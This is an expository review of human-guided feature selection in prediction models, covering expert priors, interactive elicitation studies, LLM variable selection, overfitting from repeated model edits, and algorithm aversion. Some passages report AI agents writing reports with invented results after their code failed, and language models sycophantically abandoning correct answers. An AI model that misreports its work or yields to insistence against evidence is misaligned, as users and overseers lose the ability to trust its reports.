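With a penalty of 1.39, the variable is worth including if it reduces the sum of squared errors by more than 2.77σ² and there is room under the limit of k. Suppose the outcome has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.64, as in the proxy example. The variable must then explain at least 1.8 per cent of the variance with 100 patients, but only 0.0025 per cent with 70,000. If an expert gave the variable only a 1 per cent chance, the threshold with 70,000 patients would still be only about 0.008 per cent.

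If a reviewer is only guessing whether weight or body mass index predicts better, the selection should follow the data. But if a variable leaks the outcome, or if doctors' past treatment has distorted it, more records with the same fault only add statistical support for the mistake. A reviewer should use a hard constraint if she has found such a fault or considers a variable unfair, since her objection to an unfair variable doesn't depend on how well it predicts.

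Alexander and Mortveit also propose ways to combine several experts' opinions, some with odd consequences. If experts state probabilities, the method calculates the chance that a majority would vote for a variable, treating their votes as independent. Three doctors who each say 0.8 produce a combined probability of 0.896, which is too high if all three learned the same thing from the same textbook. If experts rank the variables instead, a variable that everyone ranks first gets a probability of 1, one that everyone ranks last gets 0, and the method turns both values into hard constraints. A cardiologist who ranks twelve useful variables by herself would therefore unintentionally ban the twelfth. Alexander and Mortveit have not yet published results on real or simulated data, so nobody knows how well the method predicts.

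In *A User-Guided Bayesian Framework for Ensemble Feature Selection in Life Science Applications*, Jenul, Pilz and colleagues (2021) combine a user's opinions about variables with counts of how often an algorithm selects them. A simple selection algorithm runs on many resamples of the data, and the computer adds the user's weight for each variable to the number of runs that selected it. If 45 of 100 runs select smoking and the user gives it a weight of 30, its total is 75. The influence of that weight depends on how many runs the developer chooses. With 1,000 runs on the same records, smoking would be selected about 450 times, and adding 30 would hardly matter.

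A user's conditions can be hard or soft. A set of variables that breaks a soft condition gets a lower score but isn't ruled out. For example, with a soft limit of six variables, at one setting a set that meets the limit gets 1 for compliance, a set of seven gets 0.54 and a set of eight gets 0.24, so the selection may include a seventh variable if it is valuable enough. Users should know which kind of condition they have set, because "at most six" normally means that seven is forbidden.

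### An interactive method step by step

Asking an expert about every variable is impractical when there are hundreds. In *Interactive Elicitation of Knowledge on Feature Relevance Improves Predictions*, Micallef, Sundin and colleagues (2016) built a system that decides which variables to ask about. It used the words in a scientific document's title, abstract and keywords to predict how often artificial intelligence researchers would cite the document, relative to other documents. There were 457 words and only 162 documents, half of which were used for training.

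1. The computer fits a prediction model to the training documents. It also starts a second model, which predicts which words the expert will call relevant.
2. It picks ten words to ask about. For each word, it adds its estimate of relevance to a measure of its uncertainty, and it takes the words with the highest totals. This favours both promising words and words it knows little about.
3. The expert marks each word as relevant, meaning that it goes with more citations, or not relevant. A coloured chart shows how documents with that word did in the training data.
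4. The computer updates both models. The coefficient of a relevant word now has to be positive and can be larger than before. Other words stay in the model, with a prior that pulls their coefficients towards zero. The second model uses the answers to guess the expert's view of similar words, which are words that appear in similar documents.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for 20 rounds, after which the expert has judged 200 words.

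Micallef and colleagues tested this on 23 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers with at least two years' experience in machine learning. The model explained about 7 per cent of the variance in citations on the test documents without their help and an average of 16 per cent with it, and it improved for every participant. Eleven participants got words chosen by the system and twelve got random words. The system's choices improved the predictions significantly faster in the early rounds.

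Unlike the Fragile Families results, this is direct evidence that people's judgements about variables can improve a model. However, conditions were favourable, because data were very scarce and participants knew the field. All 23 participants worked on the same small set of documents, so their results do not show that the method would succeed on another task. A prior should also contain only what the expert knew before seeing the data. Most participants said they had consulted the chart, so the model may have counted some of the training data twice.

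Other methods use the person's judgement to set the order of the search. In *Advancing Cognitive Pairwise Comparisons for Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence and Data Science* (2026), the user compares the variables, and the computer ranks them by her answers. It then tries them in that order, keeping each one only if it improves performance. When two variables overlap, the computer tries her preferred one first. If that one improves performance, the other usually has little left to add.

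### Language models that propose variables

A language model can propose variables from their names alone, because its training text includes a great deal about what causes heart disease or loan defaults. This could be useful when there are few records, but the proposals may not reflect how the variables behave in the hospital's own data. *LLM4FS* (2025) concludes that selection by language models still struggles to match methods that use the data.

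Memar, Wang and Agah (2026), in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, compared the two approaches on six datasets. The language models received each variable's name and summary statistics, such as its average and range, but nothing about how it related to the outcome in those data. The same prediction method then used each selection. The table gives some of the averages, with AUC for the three tasks that sort cases into groups and the share of variance explained for the three that predict a number:

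| Selector | Variables kept | AUC | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all variables) | 100% | 0.909 | 0.701 |
| Lasso | 67% | 0.910 | 0.620 |
| Boruta, a wrapper method | 38% | 0.899 | 0.662 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61% | 0.878 | 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 0.819 | 0.571 |

The smaller language model, Qwen, did clearly worse than the statistical methods, and not only because it kept fewer variables. Memar and colleagues also ran statistical selectors that kept about a third of the variables and used only the training data, and these selectors still generally predicted better than Qwen. Llama explained more variance than the lasso on average, but only because the lasso did badly on one dataset.

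To test whether Qwen used the meanings of variable names, the researchers hid the names or swapped them between variables while keeping the number of selected variables fixed. On the three regression tasks, the share of variance explained was 0.20 higher with real names than with hidden names, and 0.16 higher than with swapped names. On the classification tasks, real names raised AUC by less than 0.02. Real names therefore helped, but three datasets are too few to show when they will help.

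Qwen and Llama are far weaker than the best models of 2026. *LLM-FS-Agent* (2025) describes earlier work in which selecting variables from their names depended strongly on model size, so a newer model might well narrow the gap.

Some designers use a language model for advice but base the final selection on data. In *An LLM-in-the-loop RL Framework for Bioinformatics Feature Selection* (2026), a language model ranks and comments on the candidate variables, but a separate program selects among them and learns from how well its selections predict. The program considers low-ranked variables later rather than excluding them, so it can still find useful ones that the language model overlooked. People can take part in such a process too. *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Data* (2026) proposes asking an expert to compare two of a language model's suggestions only when her answer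 could change the choice and the expected gain outweighs the burden of asking.

### Exclusions stated in words

A user can tell a language model "leave out postcode" or "use few variables" without knowing any mathematics. But the model may follow the instruction incorrectly, only in part or not at all, whereas a solver cannot return a set of variables that breaks its conditions.

*LLM-Driven Reasoning for Constraint-Aware Feature Selection in Industrial Systems* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that selects from 1,030 variables to predict whether a post interests a user and is worth the user's time. Different teams maintain different groups of variables, so the researchers told a language model to draw on as few groups as possible. When it chose 500 variables to predict whether a post was worth the user's time, it drew on 96 groups, compared with the lasso's 313,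 and AUC fell from 0.747 to 0.736. But when it chose 20 variables to predict interest, it drew on 13 groups, compared with the lasso's 9.

The lasso was given no information about groups, and the researchers did not report running the language model without the instruction, so the comparison cannot show how much effect the instruction had. A solver could enforce a firm limit on the number of groups by giving each group a switch set to 0 or 1, allowing a variable only when its group's switch is 1, and capping how many switches can be 1.

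Tests outside variable selection suggest that language models usually obey a ban, but not reliably. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models had to describe a word without using certain other words, as in the game Taboo. Models that were not told the forbidden words avoided them in only 25 to 34 per cent of descriptions. When told in advance, one small model succeeded 98.5 per cent of the time, and another succeeded 92.3 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 72.2 per cent without it. According to *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), some failures occur because naming the forbidden word can make it more likely to appear.

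A test of privacy instructions is somewhat closer to excluding a variable. In *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026), language models received personal profiles and a limit on how precisely they could disclose an attribute such as occupation. Of 51,122 answers that disclosed too much when there was no limit, 81.7 per cent complied once the instructions included one. Compliance shows only that the text omitted the information, and a model could still have used the person's occupation to decide what to advise.

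Models also differ in how they fail. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) includes tests that banned a letter of the alphabet. Of GPT-5.2's 493 failures, 443 were refusals in which it pointed out that the task was impossible. Of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 628 failures, 566 were plain violations. A reviewer whose conditions conflict needs a report of the conflict, as a solver would provide, rather than a list that breaks one of them without warning.

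The closest test in model building concerns fairness. Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, asked two AI agents, AIDE and MLZero, to build programs that detect skin cancer in photographs. They used four increasingly detailed versions of the instructions. The first did not mention fairness, the second asked the agent to be fair across skin tones, the third also defined fairness as a small gap in AUC between light and dark skin, and the fourth suggested techniques as well. Each agent ran seven times with each version.

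When AIDE was asked to be fair, its programs still neither measured fairness nor looked at skin tone. Three of seven programs tried to improve fairness when AIDE was given the definition, and all seven did when it was given the suggested techniques. MLZero used skin tone as an input variable in about half of its programs when the instructions didn't mention fairness, and it kept doing so when told to be fair. None of the instructions produced a real gain in fairness for either agent. With the most detailed instructions, AIDE gave more weight to under-represented skin tones, but its programs often performed close to chance on the darkest skin, and reweighting did not fix that.

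These agents ran on OpenAI models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The experiment still distinguishes two ways an instruction can fail. An agent may not carry it out, or may carry it out without achieving what the user wanted. A solver avoids only the first failure. It will exclude postcode every time, but it can replace it with a proxy if nobody has forbidden that. Richter and colleagues also found that a software fault had stopped some of AIDE's programs from running, and that the agent had still written reports with invented results. A language model's report that it left out a variable is therefore poor evidence that it did.

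None of these tests checked whether a language model told to keep a named variable out of a selection kept out both the variable and its proxies. The developer hardly needs a test for the variable itself, because a few lines of code can compare the proposed list with the forbidden one. Proxies are harder to detect, and a language model might help find them. A reviewer could ask it which variables reveal where an applicant lives, correct its list, and give the result to a solver as hard constraints. The language model might still miss some, but the reviewer could read the list before the solver used it.

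### Objections and sycophancy

Language models may also give in too easily when a user objects. Sycophancy is their tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes regressive sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer after the user disputes it, from progressive sycophancy, in which it replaces a wrong answer with the correct one. The test uses fabricated evidence in both cases, including invented academic papers, so a model that corrects its answer because of that evidence has not shown any judgement.

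*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which language models went along with false medical information at rates of up to 100 per cent when users insisted it was true. That is the highest rate they found, and the average could be much lower. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) examines ordinary disagreement, varying the amount of reasoning and the style of language in the user's counterargument.

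These works concern answers to questions, and models may respond differently to objections about variables. To test this, an experimenter could have a language model propose variables for predicting heart disease, including smoking and attendance at cardiac rehabilitation. Some users would object that patients attend rehabilitation only after the diagnosis, which is a good reason to drop it. Others would insist just as firmly that smoking has nothing to do with the heart. If the model dropped both variables equally often, it would be responding to the users' insistence rather than their reasons. A third group should only ask the model to reconsider, since that alone might change its list.

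The experimenter would also have to distinguish between a model following the user's instruction and a model changing its assessment to agree with her. A user may be entitled to exclude smoking even if the model rates it as important, so leaving it out is not necessarily sycophantic, but telling her that smoking does not matter would be. The experimenter should therefore record whether the variable stays on the list and ask the model to estimate its importance before and after the objection.

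A solver uses the data to estimate how much performance will drop if a variable is excluded, so neither insistence nor a good argument will change the estimate. If a doctor explains that nurses record a test result only after the diagnosis, the solver will still treat that variable as useful until she excludes it. A language model could identify the leak from her explanation and look for other variables with the same fault.

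## What repeated selection does to a model's accuracy

A reviewer who adds constraints and reruns the selection several times produces several versions of the model. If the software shows a score for each version, she will probably keep the one with the best score. That score will usually overstate the model's accuracy on new cases, because it is partly due to chance patterns in the development data, the cases she used to compare the versions. This is a form of overfitting, which means adapting a model to accidents of the data at hand.

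Selecting variables can mislead even when none of them is related to the outcome. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation of this case by Freedman, who picked the variables that looked statistically significant and fitted a regression to them on the same data. The regression seemed to show significant relationships, but all of them were false.

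### Why the best score is too high

A model that is right for 80 per cent of all patients could easily score 78 or 82 per cent on a test of 500 development cases, because the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points.

Now suppose the reviewer makes 20 versions, all with a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and their scores vary independently. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. Her best version will therefore score about 83.3 per cent, which is 3.3 points better than it is. The table shows how this excess depends on the number of versions and cases:

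| Versions compared | Excess with 500 cases | Excess with 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 5 | 2.1 points | 1.0 points |
| 20 | 3.3 points | 1.7 points |
| 100 | 4.5 points | 2.2 points |

In practice, versions of a model share most of their variables, so their scores are correlated. If the development data happen to include many easy patients, all 20 scores rise together, which favours no single version. Only the cases on which the versions disagree affect which one scores highest. If any two versions disagree about 5 per cent of the cases, the correlation between their scores is about 0.84. This multiplies the excess by √(1 − 0.84), reducing it from 3.3 points to about 1.3.

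Correlation between versions protects her less if she builds each version on the last one, because small edits can add up to a large difference between the first version and the last. Suppose each edit changes the predictions for five of the 500 cases, is equally likely to correct or spoil each one, and affects different cases from the other edits. If she keeps an edit only when the score rises, each edit adds an average of 0.19 points to the displayed score. After 20 edits, the score is almost four points too high on average.

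In these examples the model gets no worse, but the reviewer wastes her time and believes in an improvement that didn't happen. She does real harm when she drops a useful variable because the score happened to dip, or passes over a better version that scored lower by chance.

### The impact study

Wu and colleagues tested this with real models in their "impact study". The participants were 25 people from their university who had taken a machine-learning course or built models. Each participant got a random sample of 400 film reviews as training data and 100 more as development data. The researchers scored the models on another 2,500 reviews, kept as test data, to see whether the edits had helped.

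The model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It started with about 6,460 variables, each one to three words long. Participants judged the 56 words most informative about whether a review was positive. For each word, the computer trained one model with it and one without it, and displayed both models' F1 scores on the development data. If the participant rejected the word, the computer removed it from the model before going on to the next.

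The average F1 score rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the development data but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on the test data. A participant who looked only at the screen would have seen a four-point gain that did not carry over to new reviews.

The safe conclusion from Wu and colleagues' study is that interactive selection did not improve the models on average. They write in places that the practitioners made their models worse, but their test does not establish this (p = 0.230). That p-value is also hard to reconcile with the standard deviation they give for the change in test score, 0.019. With 25 people, a standard deviation that small would put the average fall nearly three standard errors below zero, which should have been significant.

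The models also did not improve steadily. Wu and colleagues plot the scores of four participants over the 56 decisions, and all four rise and fall repeatedly, including those of a participant whose model ended up better on both sets of data. The researchers looked for factors that distinguished the participants whose models improved, such as the order of the words or the number they kept, but found none. They attributed the differences mostly to chance.

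The displayed scores were probably very noisy. Removing one of about 6,460 variables seemed to change F1 by four to five points on average, which is implausibly large for a real effect. With only 100 development reviews, an accuracy score near 77 per cent has a standard error of about four points, and the randomness in training random forests adds more noise.

Participants did not follow these scores closely because they trusted their own knowledge of the words more. They rejected 28.3 words on average, and the scores favoured rejecting 14.2 of those, compared with about 13 expected if participants had ignored the scores. The development score still rose by four points, so even a weak tendency to follow a noisy score may inflate the development score. Participants' own knowledge guided most of their choices but did not improve the models either.

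### Simulated users

People get tired after 56 words, so Wu and colleagues also simulated users who kept editing until the computer had rejected 1,000 changes in a row. Some simulated users accepted a change only if the development score rose. Others went only by the emotional strength of the words, and a third group combined the two in the proportions the practitioners had used. The researchers also varied how the user edited the model:

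- deleting variables
- replacing a word with longer phrases that contain it
- working through the documents that the model got most wrong

They tested every combination of these conditions with three datasets, three dataset sizes, three learning algorithms and four strengths of regularisation, a penalty on complexity like the lasso's. They ran each combination 100 times, for a total of 97,200 runs.

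None of the three ways of deciding or the three ways of editing improved the models on average. Wu and colleagues found no advantage for the mixed strategy, which they had expected to do less harm than following either the score or prior knowledge alone.

The averages combine results that varied by task, amount of data and kind of model. Selection slightly improved accuracy on film reviews and slightly reduced it on tweets and in sorting spam from genuine emails. It helped when the user had 500 documents for training and development together, made no clear difference with 1,000, and did harm with 5,000. Logistic regression models got worse, while the other two kinds showed no significant change. Selection improved models with very strong regularisation, but only because the regularisation had made them so poor, and they were still worse than models with ordinary settings and no human help.

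The spam results are weak evidence about informed people, because the simulated users' "prior knowledge" came from a dictionary of positive and negative words. Nobody who understood spam would choose a filter's variables by their emotional strength. The simulated users who followed only the score did not rely on this dictionary, and they also gained nothing on average.

Wu and colleagues studied one activity, keeping or dropping words, in simple text classification, and do not claim that interactive machine learning fails in general. Their dictionary ignored context, so it treated "Oscar" as neutral even in film reviews. The participants had no stake in the model and might have paid more attention to the scores if the model had been their own. They also saw no explanation of how the model worked. In an earlier experiment by Kulesza and others, models generally improved when people had such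 explanations. The software applied every decision in full, though it could have treated each one as evidence that might be wrong.

The experiment is also limited because participants could remove at most 56 of 6,460 variables, less than 1 per cent, and could not add any. A cardiologist who replaces one of six variables changes her model far more, for better or worse. She may also know of a fault in the records, while film reviewers have no comparable special knowledge about the word "awful".

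### Expert input with small datasets

The case for human selection is strongest when data are scarce. The Bayesian thresholds in the previous section suggest this, as does the citation experiment by Micallef and colleagues, in which experts' answers improved a model that had very little training data.

Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2016), in *Knowledge Elicitation via Sequential Probabilistic Inference for High-Dimensional Prediction*, asked ten students and researchers about 824 words and phrases from Amazon reviews of kitchen products. Participants marked each one as relevant to the star rating, not relevant, or uncertain. Their answers improved the predictions of a model trained on only 100 reviews. The predictions improved faster when the computer first selected the words whose answers had the largest expected effect on the predictions.

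The same researchers used restaurant reviews and a simulated expert to compare asking questions with adding data. Starting from 100 reviews and an error of 1.20, they could reduce the error to 1.18 by asking 25 well-chosen questions, adding 94 reviews at random, or adding 12 carefully chosen reviews. Questions about variables may therefore be a good substitute for data that nobody can collect. But the error fell by less than 2 per cent, and a real person might know less than the simulated expert, whose knowledge of which words mattered came from a model trained on roughly 3,000 other reviews.

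People can contribute more than judgments of relevance. In the user study in *Interactive Prior Elicitation of Feature Similarities for Small Sample Size Prediction* (2016), ten students judged which variables were similar, and their judgments also reduced the test error with 100 training samples.

Sundin, Peltola and colleagues (2017) ran a harder test in medicine, described in *Improving drug sensitivity predictions in precision medicine through active expert knowledge elicitation*. They wanted to predict how strongly cells from 51 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, would respond to 12 drugs, using 3,032 genetic variables for each patient. Two experts answered questions about 2,016 pairs of a drug and a variable. They could say that the variable was relevant, and whether it made the cells more or less sensitive to the drug.

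The table gives the results on patients left out of training. The C-index is the chance that the model puts two patients in the right order, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Expert | C-index | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Doctoral candidate | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Senior researcher | 0.65 | 0.86 |

The senior researcher's answers helped with all 12 drugs. The doctoral candidate's contribution is less impressive, because ridge regression reached a C-index of 0.62 without an expert. The senior researcher answered "I don't know" to 88 per cent of the questions and gave a direction in 206 of the remaining 245. The doctoral candidate gave 453 answers but a direction in only 81. Sundin and colleagues found that directions improved the predictions more than relevance alone, which fits Dawes's view that experts are good at knowing the direction of a relationship.

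Both experts had seen the data before. The researchers asked them to answer from their own knowledge without looking at the data, but each of the 51 patients served in turn as a test case, so anything the experts remembered could have made the results look better than they were. With only two experts, we also can't tell whether seniority explains the difference between them.

### Answers that repeat the data

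As in the citation experiment, the computer may count its training data twice, in this case because an expert who has seen its estimates repeats them to it. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) measured this problem and proposed a correction in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*.

Forty-eight students and researchers took part in the study, and 45 gave usable answers. They used sliders to state the probability that each of 70 words was relevant to the star rating of a kitchen product. For 23 participants, every slider started at zero. For the other 22, each slider started at the probability the computer had estimated for that word from 500 training reviews, and the participants knew this.

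The correction assumes that a participant combines her own knowledge with the displayed estimate as a perfectly rational person would. It then works backwards to what she must have known herself. If p is the displayed probability and f is her answer, the strength of her own evidence is

[f / (1 − f)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)]

For the word "best", the computer displayed 0.89 and the average answer was 0.90. The evidence is the ratio of their odds, 9 ÷ 8.1, or about 1.1, where 1 would mean that the person added nothing. Without the correction, the computer would treat the person's 0.90 as independent support and raise its own estimate to about 0.99. For "recommend", the computer displayed 0.16 and the average answer was 0.74, so the evidence is about 15, and people clearly knew something that the training data had not shown.

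The results on 4,649 test reviews were as follows:

| Participants' answers | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.835 |
| Without seeing the estimates | 1.749 |
| After seeing the estimates, used directly | 1.744 |
| After seeing the estimates, corrected | 1.705 |

The correction helped for all 22 participants and increased the average gain from their answers by over 40 per cent. It also reduced the correlation between the answers and the machine's estimates from 0.46 to about −0.02. At least for a single round on an easy subject, the correction seems to work fairly well even though people are not perfectly rational and some may have left a slider near its starting point out of laziness.

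The amount of data does not readily explain the failure in the impact study, since Wu and colleagues gave each participant 400 training reviews, fewer than the 500 in the slider experiment. The two studies differ more in how the computer used people's judgements. Daee and colleagues let each answer shift a probability, and participants could skip words they were unsure about. In the impact study, one click removed a word permanently, and participants then saw a new score, which could lead them to react to noise. This difference may well be why one study found a benefit and the other did not, although no experiment has varied it alone.

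### When the data will change

A reviewer's edit can lower the test score and still improve the model where people will use it, as with the "clinic" variable described earlier. Suppose rejecting that variable reduces accuracy from 82 to 80 per cent at the cardiologist's own hospital but raises it from 74 to 79 per cent elsewhere. Her edit would look like a mistake on the usual test data, which would show only the drop at her own hospital.

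The film reviews in the impact study came from a single collection, so the experiment could not have detected a benefit of this kind. Testing both versions on records from another hospital or a later year could reveal one. Without such records, the reviewer has to rely on her reasons for expecting a change. She should write them down before she sees the scores, because it is easy to think of reasons afterwards for keeping a version she likes.

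### Remedies

The basic remedy is the untouched test data described in the first section. A score on those cases still varies by chance, but the reviewer's choices have not inflated it. She should also score the machine's original selection on the same cases, or she cannot tell whether her edits helped. If she is disappointed by the result and edits again, the test data become development data and she needs new test data. This is hard to avoid with some interactive tools because, as Wu and colleagues point out, they have no separate development set.

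When there are too few cases to set many aside, developers can use nested validation. They divide the data into, for example, five parts, run the whole selection on four of them, including every comparison between versions, and score only the final choice on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has served once as the test, then average the five scores. The average estimates how well the selection procedure works, so the developers can then apply the procedure to all the data. This is awkward with a human reviewer, because she would have to do her work five times and would remember in later runs what she learned in earlier ones, partly from cases that are now supposed to be new to her. A different reviewer could take each run, but the average would then estimate how well the procedure works with reviewers of that kind, not with her.

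Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, which lets people consult the same reserved data many times. The reviewer can consult those data only through a program called Thresholdout. For each version she submits, the program compares the score on the training data with the score on the holdout. If the two are close, within about one point for instance, it returns only the training score. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with a little random noise added. After it has done this a set number of times, it stops returning scores. The reviewer learns very little about the holdout unless she overfits, so she has little to adapt her next version to.

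In theory, the number of versions she can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that she does not overfit too often. In practice, the guarantee requires a lot of data. With the constants in the main theorem, she would need about 23 million cases to make 20 checks with a budget of five and be 95 per cent confident that every answer is within five points of the truth. If she fixed all 20 versions in advance, she would need about 1,300 under a standard bound. The proof covers the worst case, so the program may work well with far fewer cases, but a hospital could not cite the theorem as its reason for believing that it does.

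Their second program, SparseValidate, gives only yes-or-no answers, such as whether a version falls short of a required score. Twenty answers can form about a million sequences, and the reviewer's next version could depend on which one occurred. If the program stops after two failures, only 211 sequences are possible. The risk of a misleading result grows at most in proportion to the number of possible sequences. With 2,000 holdout cases and 211 sequences, the chance that the next version's holdout score is wrong by five points or more is below 2 per cent. With a million sequences, the same calculation gives no assurance. Hiding the exact score is therefore a simple precaution, even for developers who never use SparseValidate.

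Limiting the number of rounds also helps, but less than adding cases does. In the first table, cutting the versions from 20 to five reduces the excess from 3.3 points to 2.1, while quadrupling the number of cases halves it. A strict limit may also stop an expert before she has told the computer what she knows. Participants in the citation experiment answered questions for 20 rounds, and their answers kept improving the predictions. It makes more sense to limit how often the reviewer sees a score than how many questions she answers.

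Showing the user more information probably won't solve this problem. *Orbit* (2024), which presents a tool for designing systems that rank items by several goals at once, claims to avoid it by displaying both individual examples and overall results. But participants in the impact study saw ten examples of each word as well as an overall score, and their scores still rose on the development data but not on the test data.

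Finally, the developer can record the expert's view before showing her any scores. This guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, which *What Do You Think?* lists among the known biases in expert opinion. It does not guard against availability bias, the tendency to give too much weight to easily recalled events. For example, a cardiologist who treated two young smokers last week may overrate smoking even if she has seen no scores.

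The slider experiment suggests that recording people's views before they see the machine's estimates leads to higher error. The error was 1.749 with answers from people who had not seen the estimates, and 1.705 with answers from people who had seen and corrected them. Perhaps the estimates drew attention to words the machine had misjudged, or perhaps starting the sliders at zero held down the other group's answers. A developer could get both an independent view and the lower error by asking the expert before and after she sees the estimates. Any change in her answer would show how far the estimates had moved her.

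## How control over variables affects trust and use of advice

Letting people edit a model's variables often doesn't make the model more accurate, but a hospital might still offer that control if it made doctors more willing to follow good advice. In forecasting research, people accept a model more readily when they can adjust its forecasts, but that is control over the model's output. The few experiments that come closer to control over variables have mostly found no effect on trust or reliance.

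### Adjusting a forecast

In the first of four experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict how 20 real high-school students had ranked in a mathematics test. Participants saw the same nine facts about each student that a statistical model used. The researchers told participants, truthfully, that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

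Most participants then had to choose whether a bonus of up to $5 would depend on the model's forecasts or on their own. Some could not change the model's forecasts. Others could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, or replace any 10 of the 20. About three quarters of those who could adjust the model chose it, compared with 32 per cent of those who could not.

Two larger experiments online gave similar results. In one, 1,040 people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. In the other, 816 people forecast the students' ranks again, with tighter limits on adjustment for some of them. The table shows how many people chose the model:

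| Experiment | Fixed model | Adjustable model |
|---|---|---|
| Students, laboratory | 32% | 76% (each forecast by up to 10 percentiles), 73% (any 10 forecasts) |
| US states, online | 47% | 75% (each forecast by up to 5 ranks), 77% (any 10 forecasts) |
| Students, online | 47% | 71% (up to 10 percentiles), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) |

An adjustable model is more attractive to people who think they know something the model does not, which explains part of this effect. But it hardly explains why 68 per cent accepted a model they could adjust by only two percentiles. Such small changes could alter a person's average error by at most two percentiles, and the bonus fell by 10 cents for every five percentiles of average error. People who chose the model also did not use all the freedom they had. With limits of 10, 5 and 2 percentiles, they moved its forecasts by an average of 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3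 percentiles.

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control but hardly care how much. The evidence that the amount hardly matters is less precise than it seems. With about 200 people in each group, the data are compatible with anything from a 12-point advantage for the loosest limit over the tightest to a 6-point disadvantage.

The size of the effect also varies. The laboratory experiment and the second online experiment used the same forecasting task. Letting participants adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles raised the share who chose the model by 44 percentage points in the laboratory and by 24 online. Most of this difference arose because online participants were more willing to choose the model when they could not adjust it. They could earn a bonus of only 50 cents, so they may have cared less about whether their own forecasts or the model's were used.

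Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the experiment with a new task and asked whether people would still want to adjust a model if they could see how it worked. A final sample of 280 people, taking part online, predicted hourly bicycle rentals from six variables, such as temperature and time of day. About half saw graphs of how each variable affected the model's predictions. Some participants had to choose between using the model's predictions unchanged and not using them at all, some could change each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, and the rest saw the predictions and could use them as they liked.

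Among those who had to choose, 73.9 per cent accepted the adjustable model and 51.1 per cent the fixed one, almost the same gap as in the earlier online experiments. The graphs made much less difference. Of the people who saw them, 63.9 per cent accepted the model, compared with 60.2 per cent of those who did not.

That difference of 3.7 points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −10 to +18, so the graphs may still have a useful effect. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 people to reliably detect the small effect they saw on forecasting errors. Participants saw the graphs only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and nobody checked whether they had studied them. The researchers found no sign that graphs and adjustment reinforced or replaced each other, but they tested this on errors, not on the choice of model.

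### After the model makes mistakes

People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, so their first choice is a poor guide to whether they will keep using it. In Dietvorst and colleagues' fourth experiment, 818 people completed two sets of ten forecasts. For the first set, half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely. Participants rated their satisfaction with their method and their confidence in it. They then learned how far off their forecasts had been, gave new ratings and chose a method for the second set.

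At first, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied, although not significantly more confident. After the feedback, satisfaction and confidence fell significantly only among people who had used the fixed model, even though their forecasts had been slightly more accurate than the others'. Being able to adjust the model seems to have made people more willing to use it unchanged. For the second set, 30 per cent of those who had had this control chose to do so, compared with 12 per cent of the others.

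Two features of the design weaken this conclusion. First, people with the fixed model made no forecasts of their own in the first set and only looked at the model's, so they were less involved in the task as well as less in control. Second, the feedback was about the final forecasts, so people who had adjusted the model's forecasts could not tell how much of the error was their own, while people with the fixed model knew that all of it was the model's. The adjusters may have kept their confidence because they had learned less about the model, rather than because they were more tolerant of its mistakes.

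People who made limited adjustments were about as accurate as those who used the model alone. In the second set, people who chose to adjust by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who left the model alone and 20.3 for those who adjusted it freely. People chose their own methods, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

### Choosing the algorithm or the variables

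People can also influence a model before it makes forecasts. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* reports that letting forecasters select the model and its settings can make them more satisfied and reduce their later adjustments. A company might therefore let its staff choose the model, hoping they will adjust the forecasts less.

Cheng and Chouldechova separately tested two kinds of control over the process, choosing the training algorithm and changing the input variables, and compared them with control over the output. Letting people choose the training algorithm reduced algorithm aversion, but letting them change the input variables did not. People who controlled both the process and the output were no less averse than people who controlled only one.

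This is the most direct evidence on whether control over variables makes people more willing to use a model, and it is discouraging. But "did not reduce aversion" usually means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference. If that is the case here, control over inputs may still have an effect too small for them to detect. To show that the two kinds of control differ, the researchers would have to compare them directly, because a significant result for algorithms and a non-significant one for inputs is not enough.

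The experiment also leaves unclear why control helps. Dietvorst and colleagues suspect that people dislike a fixed model because they cannot step in when it seems wrong about a particular case. Choosing an algorithm in advance doesn't allow that, so if it reduces aversion, there must be another reason. Bohlen and colleagues mention a sense of ownership. A person who has picked the algorithm might well feel that the model is partly hers, but picking the variables should produce the same feeling.

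One possible answer, which nobody seems to have tested, is that people have more opinions about variables than about algorithms. A cardiologist who has to cut twelve variables to six must leave out some that she thinks matter, which may remind her how much the model ignores. Choosing between a decision tree and a linear formula doesn't require her to give up anything she cares about.

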